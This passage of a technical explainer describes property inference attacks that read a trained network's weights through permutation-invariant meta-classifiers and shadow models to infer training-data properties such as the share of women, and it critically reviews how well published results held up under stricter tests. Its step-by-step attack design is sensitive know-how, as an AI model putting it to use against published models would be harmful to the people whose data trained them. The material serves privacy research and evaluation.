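where X is the set and the sum runs over its members x. The function φ turns each member into a list of numbers without regard to the others, and ρ turns the total into the answer. To average the ages 20, 30 and 70, φ can turn each age x into the pair (x, 1). The pairs add up to (120, 3), and ρ divides 120 by 3 to get 40.

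Functions of this form ignore order because φ treats each member alone, so reordering the members only reorders the terms of the sum, and ρ receives the same total. Every function f that ignores order also fits the form. To see why, suppose the possible members are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ turn member number k into 1/10^k. The set of members 2 and 5 then has the total 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.01001, which no other set shares. The position of each 1 identifies a member, so ρ can recover the whole set and return whatever f would return.

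This argument requires a countable universe, meaning that the possible members can be numbered. Real numbers are not countable, and for them Zaheer and colleagues could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size, although they conjecture that it holds in general. Neither restriction matters much to the attacker, because the architecture fixes the number of neurons in each layer and a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, which leaves only finitely many possible neurons. A more serious limitation in practice is that the theorem guarantees that suitable functions φ and ρ exist, but not that small networks can learn them from a few thousand examples.

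In *Deep Sets*, φ and ρ are neural networks that learn from examples. One experiment trained them on 100,000 sets of up to ten images of handwritten digits, with each set labeled only with the sum of its digits. Zaheer and colleagues tested the resulting model on sets of up to 50 images, and it did much better than two recurrent networks, which process the images in sequence. The best programs misread about 1% of such digits, so even with perfect addition they would get the wrong total for about 40% of the sets of 50. The model's error rate was close to that.

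### From neurons to a guess

The attack treats each layer as a set of neurons. Berthold follows the 2018 design and describes it for networks with 509 inputs, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and two outputs.

Each neuron becomes a vector of its incoming weights and its bias, which has 509 + 1 = 510 numbers in the first layer. The same small network, φ1, turns each of that layer's 32 vectors into eight numbers. Adding the 32 results elementwise gives the layer vector L1, which also has eight numbers. Each layer has its own φ because neurons in different layers have different numbers of weights.

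After the first layer, a neuron's weights are not enough to show what it computes. Suppose a second-layer neuron has a weight of 0.9 on its connection from neuron 3 of the first layer. That weight means little without some idea of what neuron 3 responds to, which differs between shadow models. The attacker therefore gives φ2 a context as well, consisting of the eight numbers that φ1 produced for each first-layer neuron. Berthold compares a neuron that adds a few selected inputs with one that adds differences between inputs. Both perform an addition, and only the context distinguishes them.

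| Layer | Neurons | Weights and bias per neuron | Context | Numbers entering φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 32 | 510 | none | 510 |
| Second hidden | 16 | 33 | 32 × 8 = 256 | 289 |
| Third hidden | 8 | 17 | 16 × 8 = 128 | 145 |
| Output | 2 | 9 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 73 |

The last step joins the four layer vectors end to end into a list of 32 numbers, which the final network, ρ, uses to predict the property. The order of the layers still matters, since L1 always comes first, so Zhang and colleagues describe the representation as an ordered collection of layers, each a group of neurons.

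### A worked example

The small network from the discussion of permutation symmetry has three hidden neurons with these weights and biases: A has 1, 2 and 0, B has 3.5, −0.6 and −0.4, and C has −1, 1 and 2. Its output neuron has the weights 2, −1 and 3 and a bias of 1. Suppose that the attacker's training has produced the following very simple meta-classifier:

- φ1 adds up a neuron's three numbers and replaces a negative result with 0.
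- φ2 adds the output neuron's first weight, its bias and the first number of the context, and also replaces a negative result with 0.
- ρ adds L1 and L2 and subtracts 12. If the result is positive, the guess is "half the faces are women's", and otherwise "30% are".

For A, φ1 gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, for B it gives 3.5 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.5, and for C it gives −1 + 1 + 2 = 2. The layer vector L1 is their sum, 7.5, and the context is the list 3, 2.5, 2. For the output neuron, φ2 gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. This neuron is the only one in its layer, so L2 is also 6. The final result is 7.5 + 6 − 12 = 1.5, and the guess is "half".

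A slight change in the weights has only a slight effect here. Changing B's second weight from −0.6 to −0.4, which rearranged the sorted list, moves φ1's result for B from 2.5 to 2.7 and L1 from 7.5 to 7.7.

### One network for all the neurons in a layer

Sharing φ1 among the neurons of a layer also makes better use of the shadow models. In the invented long-hair example, flat lists from 1,000 shadow models gave the meta-classifier only about 31 examples of the neuron in each place. With sets, φ1 processes all 32 neurons of every model, so it receives the long-hair neuron 1,000 times and needs to learn to recognise it only once. If φ1 learns to return a large number for that neuron and about 0 for the rest, the change in the neuron's weight reaches L1 nearly undiluted, instead of shrinking to a thirty-second of its size.

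The set-based meta-classifier also has far fewer parameters than one that reads the target model's parameters as a flat list, as *Inference Attacks* points out. Berthold's target models have 17,002 parameters each, so a flat meta-classifier with one hidden layer of 64 neurons needs about 1.1 million. The set-based version needs about 67,000 if each φ has a hidden layer of 64 neurons and eight outputs, and ρ is a single layer. Having fewer parameters lowers the risk that the meta-classifier memorises its few thousand shadow models instead of learning patterns that carry over to the target model.

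### Training on labelled shadow models

Each labelled shadow model now counts as one training example, whereas in the 2013 experiments it supplied many. The attacker doesn't tell the meta-classifier which layers or neurons matter. In the version Suri and Evans used, the attacker trains 800 shadow models for each candidate distribution, or 1,600 in all. Berthold adds that the shadow models must become reasonably good at their own task. Otherwise their parameters will have moved too little from their random starting values to show a pattern.

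*propinfer*, a software toolkit by EPFL dlab (2021), a data science laboratory at a Swiss university, shows the procedure in code. It is a re-implementation, not the program that Ganju and colleagues wrote. The training works as follows:

1. Shuffle the shadow models and take a batch of 32.
2. Run each model's parameters through the φ networks, the sums and ρ, which gives a score for each possible label.
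3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the correct label shrinks.
4. Adjust the parameters of all the φ networks and of ρ together, in the direction that lowers the penalty.
5. Continue with the next batch, and go through all the shadow models 20 times.

One of the settings supplied with the toolkit uses 2,048 shadow models, which gives 64 batches per pass and 1,280 adjustments in total. The shadow models' own parameters stay fixed throughout.

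The same architecture can produce other kinds of answer if the attacker changes the output of ρ. Berthold gives ρ one output for each of up to 20 bands, such as "26–50% women". Suri and Evans train the network to estimate the ratio directly by minimizing the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

### No data passes through the target model

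This meta-classifier takes only parameters as input. In the worked example, the attacker arrived at a guess without running the small network. An attacker who has downloaded a smile detector doesn't need to run it either, and needs photographs only to train the shadow models.

Other meta-classifiers use a model's behaviour. *propinfer* contains one for attackers who cannot read the parameters. It sends the same randomly chosen inputs (1,024 by default) to every shadow model and to the target, and the meta-classifier takes the models' outputs as its input. Suri and Evans cite earlier work that used activations or raw output scores on a generated set of inputs, for example to detect hidden backdoors. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) infers design details of digit classifiers, such as whether they contain a certain type of layer. One of its methods reads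 a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and another constructs an input for which the output itself reveals the answer.

Permutation symmetry is a problem for a meta-classifier that reads activations, as it is for one that reads weights, but not for one that reads outputs. For the input (2, 1), the small network outputs 6 whether A or B comes first, but its activations are 4, 6 and 1 in one order and 6, 4 and 1 in the other. An attacker who reads outputs or activations must also choose inputs on which the two groups of models behave differently, a step that an attacker who reads parameters can skip. The white-box attacks that Tian (2023) reviewed in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* all used the permutation-invariant representation of the parameters.

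### Where the invariance stops

The meta-classifier is only partly invariant to the order of neurons. Reordering the first hidden layer rearranges the rows of its weight matrix and the columns of the second layer's weight matrix. The sum in L1 runs over the rows of the first matrix, so it cancels the reordering there, but no sum runs over the columns of the second. Suri and Evans therefore overstate the invariance when they call the meta-classifier a permutation-invariant network, as does Berthold in writing that all orderings of the neurons in a layer have the same representation.

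Running the worked example again with A and B swapped shows the effect:

| | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| Results of φ1 | 3, 2.5, 2 | 2.5, 3, 2 |
| L1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Output neuron's weights | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 2, 3 |
| L2 | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | −1 + 1 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| L1 + L2 − 12 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Guess | half | 30% |

The two networks compute the same function, but the meta-classifier makes opposite predictions for them. L1 is the same in both cases, as intended. L2 differs because φ2 uses the first weight and the first number of the context, both of which now belong to B.

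The result depends on how the attacker arranges the context, and both detailed accounts arrange it by position. Berthold defines the context as the list of the previous layer's results in neuron order. The code by EPFL dlab concatenates those results in the same order and attaches the list to the weights of every neuron in the next layer. Reordering the first hidden layer therefore rearranges both the weights and the context that φ2 receives, and φ2 has separate parameters for each position in both.

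The invariance is therefore partial. Each layer vector does not depend on the order of its own layer's neurons, but only L1 is unaffected by every reordering, because the order of the network's inputs is fixed. Reordering the neurons in any hidden layer can change a later layer vector and, through it, the guess. Changes in the second layer's results also affect the third layer, because those results become part of its context.

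How much this gap matters depends on the shape of the target model. In Berthold's networks, the first layer contains 16,320 of the 17,002 parameters (96%), because it has 509 inputs and the later layers have far fewer. L1 is fully invariant and covers the first layer, so the gap probably does little harm. Training also helps, because the shadow models' neurons are in arbitrary orders. A φ2 that relies on whichever neuron comes first would often be wrong, so training should push it towards rules that work in most orders. But φ2 has to learn this, whereas the sum in L1 guarantees invariance from the start.

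The attacker could extend the guarantee with a small change to the design, multiplying each weight by the context of the neuron it comes from and adding up the products, instead of listing the weights and the context separately. For the output neuron of the small network, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2.5 + 3 × 2 = 9.5. Swapping A and B only reorders the terms, to −1 × 2.5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2, so the sum is still 9.5. Message passing on a graph works in much the same way, and later networks designed to process weights build such rules into every layer.

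Sums depend on the scale of the neurons. For the doubled version of B, φ1 gives 5 instead of 2.5 and L1 rises to 10, although the network computes the same function.

### Convolutional layers

The 2018 design handles only fully connected layers. According to Suri and Evans, earlier attacks of this type applied it to networks with two or three such layers and small data sets, or to recurrent networks with a single layer. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, so Suri and Evans extended the design to cover them.

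A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids, called channels. In the first layer, these could be the red, green and blue values of a photograph's pixels. The layer slides small filters across the grids, and each filter produces one new channel, with high values wherever a patch of the input matches the filter's pattern. A layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels has c_out filters. If each filter is k1 pixels high and k2 pixels wide, it has k1·k2·c_in weights. Together, the weights of all the filters form a four-dimensional array called the kernel.

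The attacker can ignore the order of the filters, because reordering them doesn't change what the network computes as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The order of the weights within a filter does matter, because a filter that detects a vertical edge would detect something else if its weights changed places. Each filter therefore plays the role of a neuron. Suri and Evans flatten the kernel into a k1·k2·c_in by c_out matrix, so that each output channel has a list of k1·k2·c_in weights, always in the same internal order. If the layer has biases, each filter's bias is added to its list. As before, the attack then applies φ to each list, sums the c_out results, and uses context from the earlier layers.

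For example, a first layer with sixteen 3 × 3 filters for colour images has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and a bias per filter, so φ1 processes sixteen lists of 28 numbers. A second layer with 32 filters of the same size takes in sixteen channels, so each filter has 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 weights and a bias. Reordering the first layer's filters also reorders these 144 weights in blocks of nine, and the second layer's sum does not cancel that change. The fully invariant part, the first layer, is also much smaller than in Berthold's networks. It has only 448 parameters, while the second layer has 4,640, so for convolutional networks less of the invariance comes from the architecture and more has to be learned.

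Suri and Evans tested the extension on celebrity portrait classifiers that they trained from scratch. Each had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the smallest design they could find that did its task reasonably well. The attack could distinguish some property ratios with better-than-chance accuracy, so the method carries over to networks of this depth.

### Which layers carry the signal

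Each layer has its own φ and its own layer vector, so an attacker can leave layers out and see how much worse the attack becomes. Suri and Evans conclude from such comparisons that one or a few layers hold most of the information. For the portrait classifiers, they compared meta-classifiers that used only the convolutional layers, only the fully connected layers, or all of them. They measured the result in n_leaked, the number of records drawn from the training distribution that an ideal observer would need to learn as much as the attack revealed.

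| Property and target model | Convolutional layers only | Fully connected layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women, smile detector | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Share of older people, sex classifier | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

When the attack infers the share of women, using only the convolutional layers gives three quarters of the n_leaked value reached with all layers. For the share of older people, using only the fully connected layers works better than using the whole network. Extra layers can therefore lower performance, presumably because they give the meta-classifier more numbers to fit but little more information about the property. Suri and Evans's chart caption gives the share of women as the example of this effect, but in their results it occurs for age.

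The evidence for concentration is modest. All six values are well below one record, so these are differences between weak attacks. The two rows also come from classifiers with different tasks, so it is impossible to tell whether the property or the task determines which layers are informative. Suri and Evans suggest only that some layers' parameters probably capture a given property better than others.

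An attacker who knew in advance which layers to use could train a smaller meta-classifier, which is the saving Suri and Evans have in mind. The attacker would still have to train all 1,600 shadow models in full, because no layer's parameters are final until the whole network has finished training.

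## What the 2018 experiments showed and how they fared in stricter tests

In experiments that Ganju and colleagues presented in 2018, the set-based attack picked the right candidate distribution at least 85% of the time. Three years later, Suri and Evans repeated two of the experiments with stricter controls. The attack still succeeded almost every time in one, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 62% in the other.

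### Flat lists, sorted lists and sets compared

According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2018 experiments used four real datasets. US Census Income holds facts about adults, such as age, race and education, and the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CelebA contains celebrity portraits. The fourth holds readings from hardware performance counters, which count events inside a computer's processor. The target models were fully connected networks with two or three layers.

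On the census data, one attack had to determine whether the training set was 38% or 65% women, and another whether it was 0% or 87% white. A third comparison, between 42% and 59% men, had a smaller gap. Some properties, such as whether the training images were noisy, were not proportions of people.

Ganju and colleagues trained 800 shadow models for each candidate distribution. Their attack made one guess per target model, so their results are distinguishing accuracies, unlike the 2013 percentages. The table compares the three ways of presenting a network to the meta-classifier.

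| What the meta-classifier reads | Distinguishing accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flat list of parameters | 55% to 77% in most experiments |
| Sorted list | higher than the flat list in every experiment |
| Sets of neurons | 85% to 100% |

At 55% accuracy, the attacker's advantage is 0.10, close to guessing, and at 85% it is 0.70. The survey *Inference Attacks* reports an improvement over the flat list of 30 percentage points at the bottom of the range and 27 at the top. The first figure matches the table, but the second does not, since going from 77% to 100% is a gain of 23 points. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the flat list cover most but not all of the experiments, so the flat list may have done better in a few easy ones.

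### Attractive faces and patched processors

The paper also contains two case studies of classifiers that someone might plausibly publish. In the first, Ganju and colleagues showed that a smile detector leaked information about the relative attractiveness of the people in its training portraits.

Parisot and colleagues describe how this kind of target works. A pre-trained network turns each portrait into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, and a small fully connected network learns to classify the embeddings. The attacker reads only the second network, and so avoids convolutional layers, which the 2018 design couldn't handle. The inputs also stay in a fixed order. If the attacker's shadow models use the same pre-trained network as the target, the tenth number of the embedding means the same thing in all of them, just as a column of census data does.

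The people who labelled the portraits judged which faces were attractive, and their judgements may correlate with other labels, such as youth or sex. A training set with more "attractive" faces could then also have more young women. The meta-classifier would be right about attractiveness even if the differences it had learned to recognise came from age. This wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wants the answer, as long as the same attributes are correlated in the owner's data.

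In the second case study, the target model detects Bitcoin mining, a heavy computation that earns new bitcoins and that criminals sometimes run secretly on other people's machines. The detector takes the processor's performance counters as input. The attacker wanted to know whether the machines in the training logs had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws made public in January 2018 that let a program read memory that should be off limits to it. The detector's owner might be a cloud provider, and an intruder would like to know whether its machines are still vulnerable.

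The patches changed how processors and operating systems handle some common operations, so they probably changed the counter readings too. If so, every training record from a patched machine carries a trace of the patch. The smile detector's two candidate distributions, by contrast, differ only in the proportion of attractive faces. Inferring whether the mining detector was trained on logs from patched or unpatched machines is more like telling 0% from 100%, which is easier. But if the two kinds of log also came from different machines, or from the same machines doing different work, the meta-classifier could have learned those differences instead.

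### The census experiments repeated

Suri and Evans first reran the census attack in its original form and obtained nearly the same accuracies as the 2018 paper. In that form, the attacker's shadow models and the target models could be trained on the same people's records. The size of the training set and the share of high earners in it could also vary with the property.

Suri and Evans then changed the design. They divided the data between the attacker and the trainer with no overlap, and each side drew its training sets at random from its own part. All the training sets had the same size and the same share of high earners. They tested the meta-classifiers on 1,000 target models per candidate distribution, ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

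| Candidate distributions | Reported in 2018 | Strict design |
|---|---|---|
| 38% or 65% women | 97% | 62.1% |
| 0% or 87% white | 100% | 99.9% |

In the first comparison, the attacker's advantage falls from 0.94 to about 0.24. An attacker who examines one model would be wrong nearly four times in ten, even though the two candidate shares of women differ by 27 percentage points. Suri and Evans conclude that in the original design the meta-classifier was mostly detecting other differences between the data sets rather than the share of women.

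The comparison by race survived, probably because training a network on data with no white people leaves a clear trace in its weights. If race enters the income classifier as one column per category, the column for white holds 1 for white people and 0 for everyone else. During training, the change in a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its input. If the column always holds 0, the weights attached to it stay at their random starting values (unless the training algorithm also shrinks all weights a little at each step). In a training set that is 87% white, the column holds 1 in most records, and the weights move a great deal. The meta-classifier receives the weight for this column in the same position for every neuron of every shadow model.

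The meta-classifier could barely detect less extreme differences in race when Suri and Evans compared half-white training sets with sets of other proportions. The 99.9% result is therefore evidence that the attack can detect the complete absence of a group, but not that it can measure the group's share.

### How a meta-classifier can be right for the wrong reason

Each control removes a clue that would let an attack get the answer without reading the property from the weights. The examples below use invented numbers to show how these clues arise.

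A meta-classifier meant to detect the proportion of women in a training set may instead detect the set's size. Suppose a researcher has a pool of 10,000 people, of whom 3,800 are women, and makes a version with 65% women in the simplest way, by discarding men. Keeping all 3,800 women leaves room for only 2,046 men, so the new set has 5,846 people. If training takes 20 passes through the data in batches of 100, it adjusts the weights 2,000 times on the full pool but only about 1,170 times on the reduced set. Weights adjusted fewer times have typically moved less far from their starting values. A meta-classifier can learn to recognise this from the general size of the weights, which doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. It would then classify any network trained on less data as "65% women".

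A meta-classifier may infer the share of women in a training set from the share of high earners. Suppose 30% of the men in the pool earn more than $50,000, and 10% of the women. A training set with 38% women then has 0.62 × 30% + 0.38 × 10% = 22.4% high earners, and one with 65% women has 17%. The bias of the output neuron tends to reflect this share. In a network with one output that had learned only how common high earners are, the bias would settle at ln(0.224 / 0.776), or about −1.24, for the first training set and about −1.59 for the second. This bias is easy to find in any of the three representations. A meta-classifier that relied on it would give the same answer for two networks trained on equal shares of high earners, whatever their shares of women.

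**Shared records.** In the early attacks, as Suri and Evans describe them, a model learned from either the original data set or a version biased towards some attribute, so the two candidate training sets were close to being two particular lists of people. Suppose the list with 65% women includes unusually many nurses. All the shadow models trained on it pick up a small peculiarity from the nurses, and the meta-classifier learns to associate that peculiarity with "65% women". If the target model learned from the same list, it has the same peculiarity, and the meta-classifier guesses correctly. If the trainer draws different people, there are probably fewer nurses among them, so the target model probably lacks the peculiarity. If the attacker draws a new sample for each shadow model, the peculiarity varies between models with the same label, so the meta-classifier is unlikely to rely on it.

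The objection to shared records is the strongest of the three, because a real attacker rarely has the owner's data, and one who did could count the women in it directly. The objection to unequal sizes is nearly as strong, since an owner's data doesn't shrink just because it contains more women.

Whether to control for label balance is more debatable. Women in this population earn less, so a training set with more women would contain fewer high earners, and an attacker could use this as a clue. The game's definition allows this, because it changes the proportions of men and women but not the makeup of each group. To keep the share of high earners at 22.4% with 65% women, the trainer has to include a larger share of high earners among the women, the men or both than the population has. The 62% may therefore be somewhat too low for an owner who sampled people without correcting for income. But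 an owner may also have collected data with an unusual share of high earners for reasons unrelated to sex, and then the clue would mislead the attacker.

Suri and Evans report only the combined effect of the controls, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall from 97% to 62%. Their rerun also covers only the set-based attack on two census properties. The 2018 comparison used the same data, with the same clues, for all three representations, so the clues alone don't explain why sets did better than lists. But the comparison may show which representation is best for detecting any difference between two groups of networks, which need not be the best one for inferring the property.

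### Botnet graphs

Another experiment by Suri and Evans isolates the effect of shared data. The target models are graph networks that detect botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers controlled by an attacker. They train on graphs of internet traffic, with about 135,000 computers per graph on average, and mark each computer as a bot or not. The graphs combine real background traffic with added bots connected according to Chord, a scheme for organising computers without a central server.

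The property is the graph's average clustering coefficient, which measures how often a computer's contacts are also in contact with each other. Four contacts form six possible pairs, so if one pair is connected, the computer's coefficient is 1/6. The average was below 0.0061 in one candidate distribution and above 0.0071 in the other. Suri and Evans chose these limits to keep the two groups of graphs apart while still letting the models find bots reasonably well.

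When the trainer and the attacker drew their graphs from the same pool, the meta-classifier needed only ten training models to classify nearly all of the 1,000 test models correctly. Its accuracy was about 51% when the two sides had separate graphs.

The use of only ten shadow models should have raised doubts. To learn how clustering affects a network's weights in general, the meta-classifier would have to separate that effect from everything else that varies between graphs. Ten examples are very few for that, though they could be plenty for recognising models trained on the same few graphs. This result is also better evidence about shared data than the census rerun, because here the reported difference between the two tests is the overlap.

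The models may still hold information about clustering even though the meta-classifier failed to detect it. A much simpler attack, which checks which of the two kinds of graph the target model performs better on, was right 63% of the time with separate data. Suri and Evans take this as a sign that better methods might succeed.

The set-based attack still worked in some of the stricter tests. Suri and Evans trained classifiers to judge from an X-ray of a hand whether the patient was above or below a certain age, then tried to infer from the classifiers what share of the training patients were female. The attack reached an average accuracy of at least 75% with candidate shares only 20 percentage points apart. None of their attacks on the share of women in the census data reached that accuracy with candidates less than 50 points apart. The X-ray classifier was built like the smile detector of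 the 2018 case study, with a pre-trained network for the images and a small fully connected network on top. The original result for attractiveness might therefore hold up better than the one for women in the census, but this is a guess based on the similar designs.

### Convolutional networks of different sizes

Parisot and colleagues expected larger networks to leak more, because a network with more parameters can retain more about its training data. To test this, they attacked nine open-mouth detectors with one to three convolutional layers and one to three fully connected layers. They used flat lists because they wanted to compare the targets rather than build the strongest possible attack.

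They repeated the attack 30 times on each design. The median accuracy ranged from 56% to 80% across designs and was below 67% for most of them. They found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the attack's accuracy.

Deciding whether men made up at least 70% of the training portraits was harder in one respect than the comparisons of 2018, because many training sets were close to the threshold. The researchers chose the share of men at random, between 70% and 100% for half of the shadow models and below 70% for the other half, so nearly a quarter of the models had a share within ten points of the threshold. Sets with 68% and 72% men need opposite answers, even though the networks trained on them must be almost the same. In the census experiment, by contrast, no training set had between 38% and 65% women.

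Most of the clues that Suri and Evans worry about were weak in this experiment. Every training set had 2,000 portraits, so size could not reveal the answer. The portraits came from a pool of more than 200,000, so two sets drawn at random would share only about 20. Label balance may have been a stronger clue, because Parisot and colleagues describe no step that equalises the share of open mouths. If women in the portraits smile with their mouths open more often than men do, a set with few women would also have fewer open mouths.

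They tuned one meta-classifier for all nine designs and think tuning it for a single design would raise accuracy. In April 2021, they also expected the 2018 representations to make the attack practical, because those had achieved nearly perfect accuracy. Suri and Evans published the first version of their rerun five months later, and since then it has been unclear how much better the set-based representation would do on these networks.

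The study also found that, for most of the nine designs, a meta-classifier given only the fully connected layers did at least as well as one given the whole network. Parisot and colleagues conclude that the leaked information seems to be in the fully connected part. Suri and Evans, however, found the convolutional layers more informative for a very similar property, the share of women in the training portraits of a smile detector. The studies used different networks and different representations, either of which could explain the disagreement. An attacker can't yet assume that the same layers will be useful in every image classifier.

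### From two answers to twenty

In a thesis at TU Wien, Berthold (2025) extended the set-based attack from two possible answers to four, five, ten and twenty. If the answers are equal bands of the share of women, two bands are each 50 percentage points wide and twenty are each 5 points wide. A blind guess is right half the time with two bands and one time in twenty with twenty bands, so an accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance with two bands but impressive with twenty.

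Berthold describes a trade-off between granularity and accuracy, in which an attacker who wants a more precise answer will be wrong more often. This is expected, because narrower bands put more training sets close to a boundary. The attacker's work also grows with the number of bands. Ganju and colleagues used 800 shadow models per answer, and at that rate twenty bands would require 16,000.

Suri and Evans's results on the census data suggest how narrow the bands can usefully be. They trained a meta-classifier to estimate the share of women directly, with sets ranging from no women to all women. Its mean squared error was 0.053, or a typical error of about 23 percentage points, compared with about 32 points for always answering "50%". An attacker with errors that large will often miss a band 10 or even 20 points wide. On the X-rays, the typical error was only about 3 points, so narrow bands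 might be realistic there.

An estimator trained on models with many different proportions can also help an attacker choose between two candidate proportions. Suri and Evans picked whichever candidate was nearer to their estimator's output. Compared with a meta-classifier trained on only those two candidates, this raised accuracy by about 15% for the X-rays and about 4% for the share of women in the smile detector's data. They think the estimator does better because it learns from a wide range of proportions.

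With more than two bands, the attacker also has to decide how heavily to penalize a near miss. If the true share is 48%, "51–75%" is a much better answer than "76–100%", but accuracy counts both as equally wrong. Berthold therefore measured mean squared error as well as accuracy, and tried five loss functions, the penalties that guide the meta-classifier's training.

Berthold also tested a hierarchical version that replaces one difficult choice with a series of easier ones, each with its own meta-classifier. The first might decide whether women make up more than half of the data, and the next might narrow their share to a 25-point range. Mistakes can accumulate because a later meta-classifier can't correct an earlier one that chose the wrong half. If each decision is right 90% of the time, two in a row are right only about 81% of the time.

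The last part of the thesis moves the attack to sequential federated learning, in which several organisations train one model in turn without showing each other their data. The second participant receives the parameters trained by the first as a normal part of the process and knows which columns the data has, so it can attack the first without stealing or extracting anything. It can also train shadow models on its own records. The two sides' records would usually not overlap, as the strict design requires. But the first participant's data may differ in size and label balance from anything the second has, and the second may not know by how much. Such differences could mislead a meta-classifier that had learned to rely on them.

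## How much leaks, and whether it matters

The attack's accuracy fell from 97% to 62% in the census rerun, but neither number measures how much the models reveal, because some pairs of proportions are much easier to tell apart than others. Suppose someone could draw a single record from the owner's data source and had to decide whether women made up 20% or 90% of it. Answering "90%" for a woman and "20%" for a man would be right 85% of the time. If the choice were between 50% and 52%, the same rule would be right only 51% of the time. An attack with 70% accuracy therefore gives less information than one record when the choice is between 20% and 90%, but much more when it is between 50% and 52%.

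Suri and Evans based n_leaked, the record count they also used to compare a network's layers, on this idea.

### From accuracy to a number of records

The derivation starts with an observer who holds n records and knows both candidate distributions. If the two are equally likely, no test can be right more often than ½ + δ/2, where δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event in the n records. With one record and a property whose share is 38% in one distribution and 65% in the other, δ is 0.27, so the best possible accuracy is 63.5%.

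For larger n, δ has no simple formula, so Suri and Evans put an upper limit on it:

1. A woman's record is 0.65 / 0.38 ≈ 1.71 times as likely under the 65% source as under the 38% source. No record has a higher ratio, because the sources contain the same kinds of women and men in different proportions.
2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most log(0.65 / 0.38).
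3. For n independent records, the divergence is n times as large.
4. By a standard inequality, δ is at most √(1 − e^(−divergence)), which here is √(1 − (0.38 / 0.65)^n).

Starting from a man's record, which is 0.62 / 0.35 times as likely under the 38% source, gives another limit with 0.35 / 0.62 in place of 0.38 / 0.65. Both limits hold, and the larger fraction gives the stricter one. If r is the larger fraction, an observer with n records can have an accuracy of at most

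½ + ½ √(1 − r^n).

Setting this equal to the attack's accuracy ω gives r^n = 4ω(1 − ω), and therefore

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log r.

For 38% and 65%, the fractions are 0.585 and 0.565, so r is 0.585 and its natural logarithm is −0.537.

| Accuracy ω | 4ω(1 − ω) | Natural logarithm | n_leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.116 | −2.151 | −2.151 / −0.537 ≈ 4.0 |
| 62.1% | 0.941 | −0.060 | −0.060 / −0.537 ≈ 0.11 |

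By the same formula, 95% accuracy is equivalent to about one record when the attack distinguishes 20% from 90%, and to 42 records when it distinguishes 50% from 52%.

Suri and Evans report a lower value for the 38% and 65% pair, about 0.03 at an accuracy of 62%. They report about 11 for the comparison between 0% and 87% white, although the formula gives 2.7 at an accuracy of 99.9%. They don't explain either difference, so it is safest to treat the published values as approximate.

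n_leaked also understates how many real records an attack is equivalent to, because the inequality in the fourth step is loose. The inequality allows an accuracy of 82% from one record, but the best possible test reaches only 63.5%. With four real records, the best test for this pair is right only about 70% of the time, and reaching 97% takes about 45. An accuracy of 62% corresponds to nearly one real record, but n_leaked gives a tenth of one. Suri and colleagues therefore describe n_leaked as the minimum number of records an attacker would need. It is more useful for comparing attacks than as a literal count.

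### Estimating the ratio directly

To estimate the ratio instead of choosing between two candidates, an attacker can use the regression version of the attack, which labels each shadow model with its property ratio. For the census data and the portraits, Suri and Evans trained shadow models at ratios from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. For the hand X-rays, they kept to ratios between 20% and 80%, because more extreme ratios left too few images to train a useful model.

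They also tested the estimator on models with intermediate shares, such as 35%, to check that it hadn't just memorized eleven answers. The estimates still followed the true values but tended towards the middle. For the share of women in the census data, most estimates fell between 20% and 60%, even when the true share was outside that range.

The leakage measure for this attack works like the margin of error in an opinion poll. An observer who draws N records and reports the share of women among them has an expected squared error of α(1 − α) / N. Setting this equal to the attack's squared error ω gives

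n_leaked = α(1 − α) / ω.

For example, if half the records are women's and the attack's squared error is 0.001, the attack estimates the share of women as accurately as a random sample of 0.25 / 0.001 = 250 records would.

This measure overstates how much weak attacks learn. Suppose an attacker ignores the model and always answers "50%". If the true share is 40%, the squared error is 0.01 and the score is 0.24 / 0.01 = 24 records. This blind guess scores about 8 records on average over true shares from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, excluding 50%, where the score would be infinite. The squared error is easier to interpret because one can compare it directly with the error of the blind guess.

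### The measurements

The table gives the results by data set. For the yes-or-no tests, Suri and Evans took the best of the set-based attack and two simpler black-box attacks. The last column is calculated from the shares they used.

| Data and property | Yes-or-no test, median n_leaked | Direct estimate, mean n_leaked | Mean squared error | Error of always guessing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, share of women | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
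| Census, share of white people | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| Smile detector, share of women | 0.3 | 10.6 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| Sex classifier, share of young people | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| Hand X-rays, share of female patients | 6.2 | 269.4 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Citation graph, average links per paper | 30.6 | – | – | – |

In most yes-or-no tests, the models leaked the equivalent of one record or less. The direct estimates scored 5 to 10 records, but a blind guess would score about as well. Measured by squared error, the attack barely improved on a blind guess for race in the census data, but it removed about 70% of the blind guess's error for the share of women in the smile detector's data. The X-ray classifiers leaked far more. Reading one was about as informative as drawing 270 patients from the hospital's records and counting the girls.

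For the citation graph, a record is one paper with its number of links. Suri and Evans derived a separate formula for this case by assuming that link counts follow Zipf's law, under which most papers have few links and a few have very many. The values ranged from about 3 records to infinity, which the formula gives when an attack is always right.

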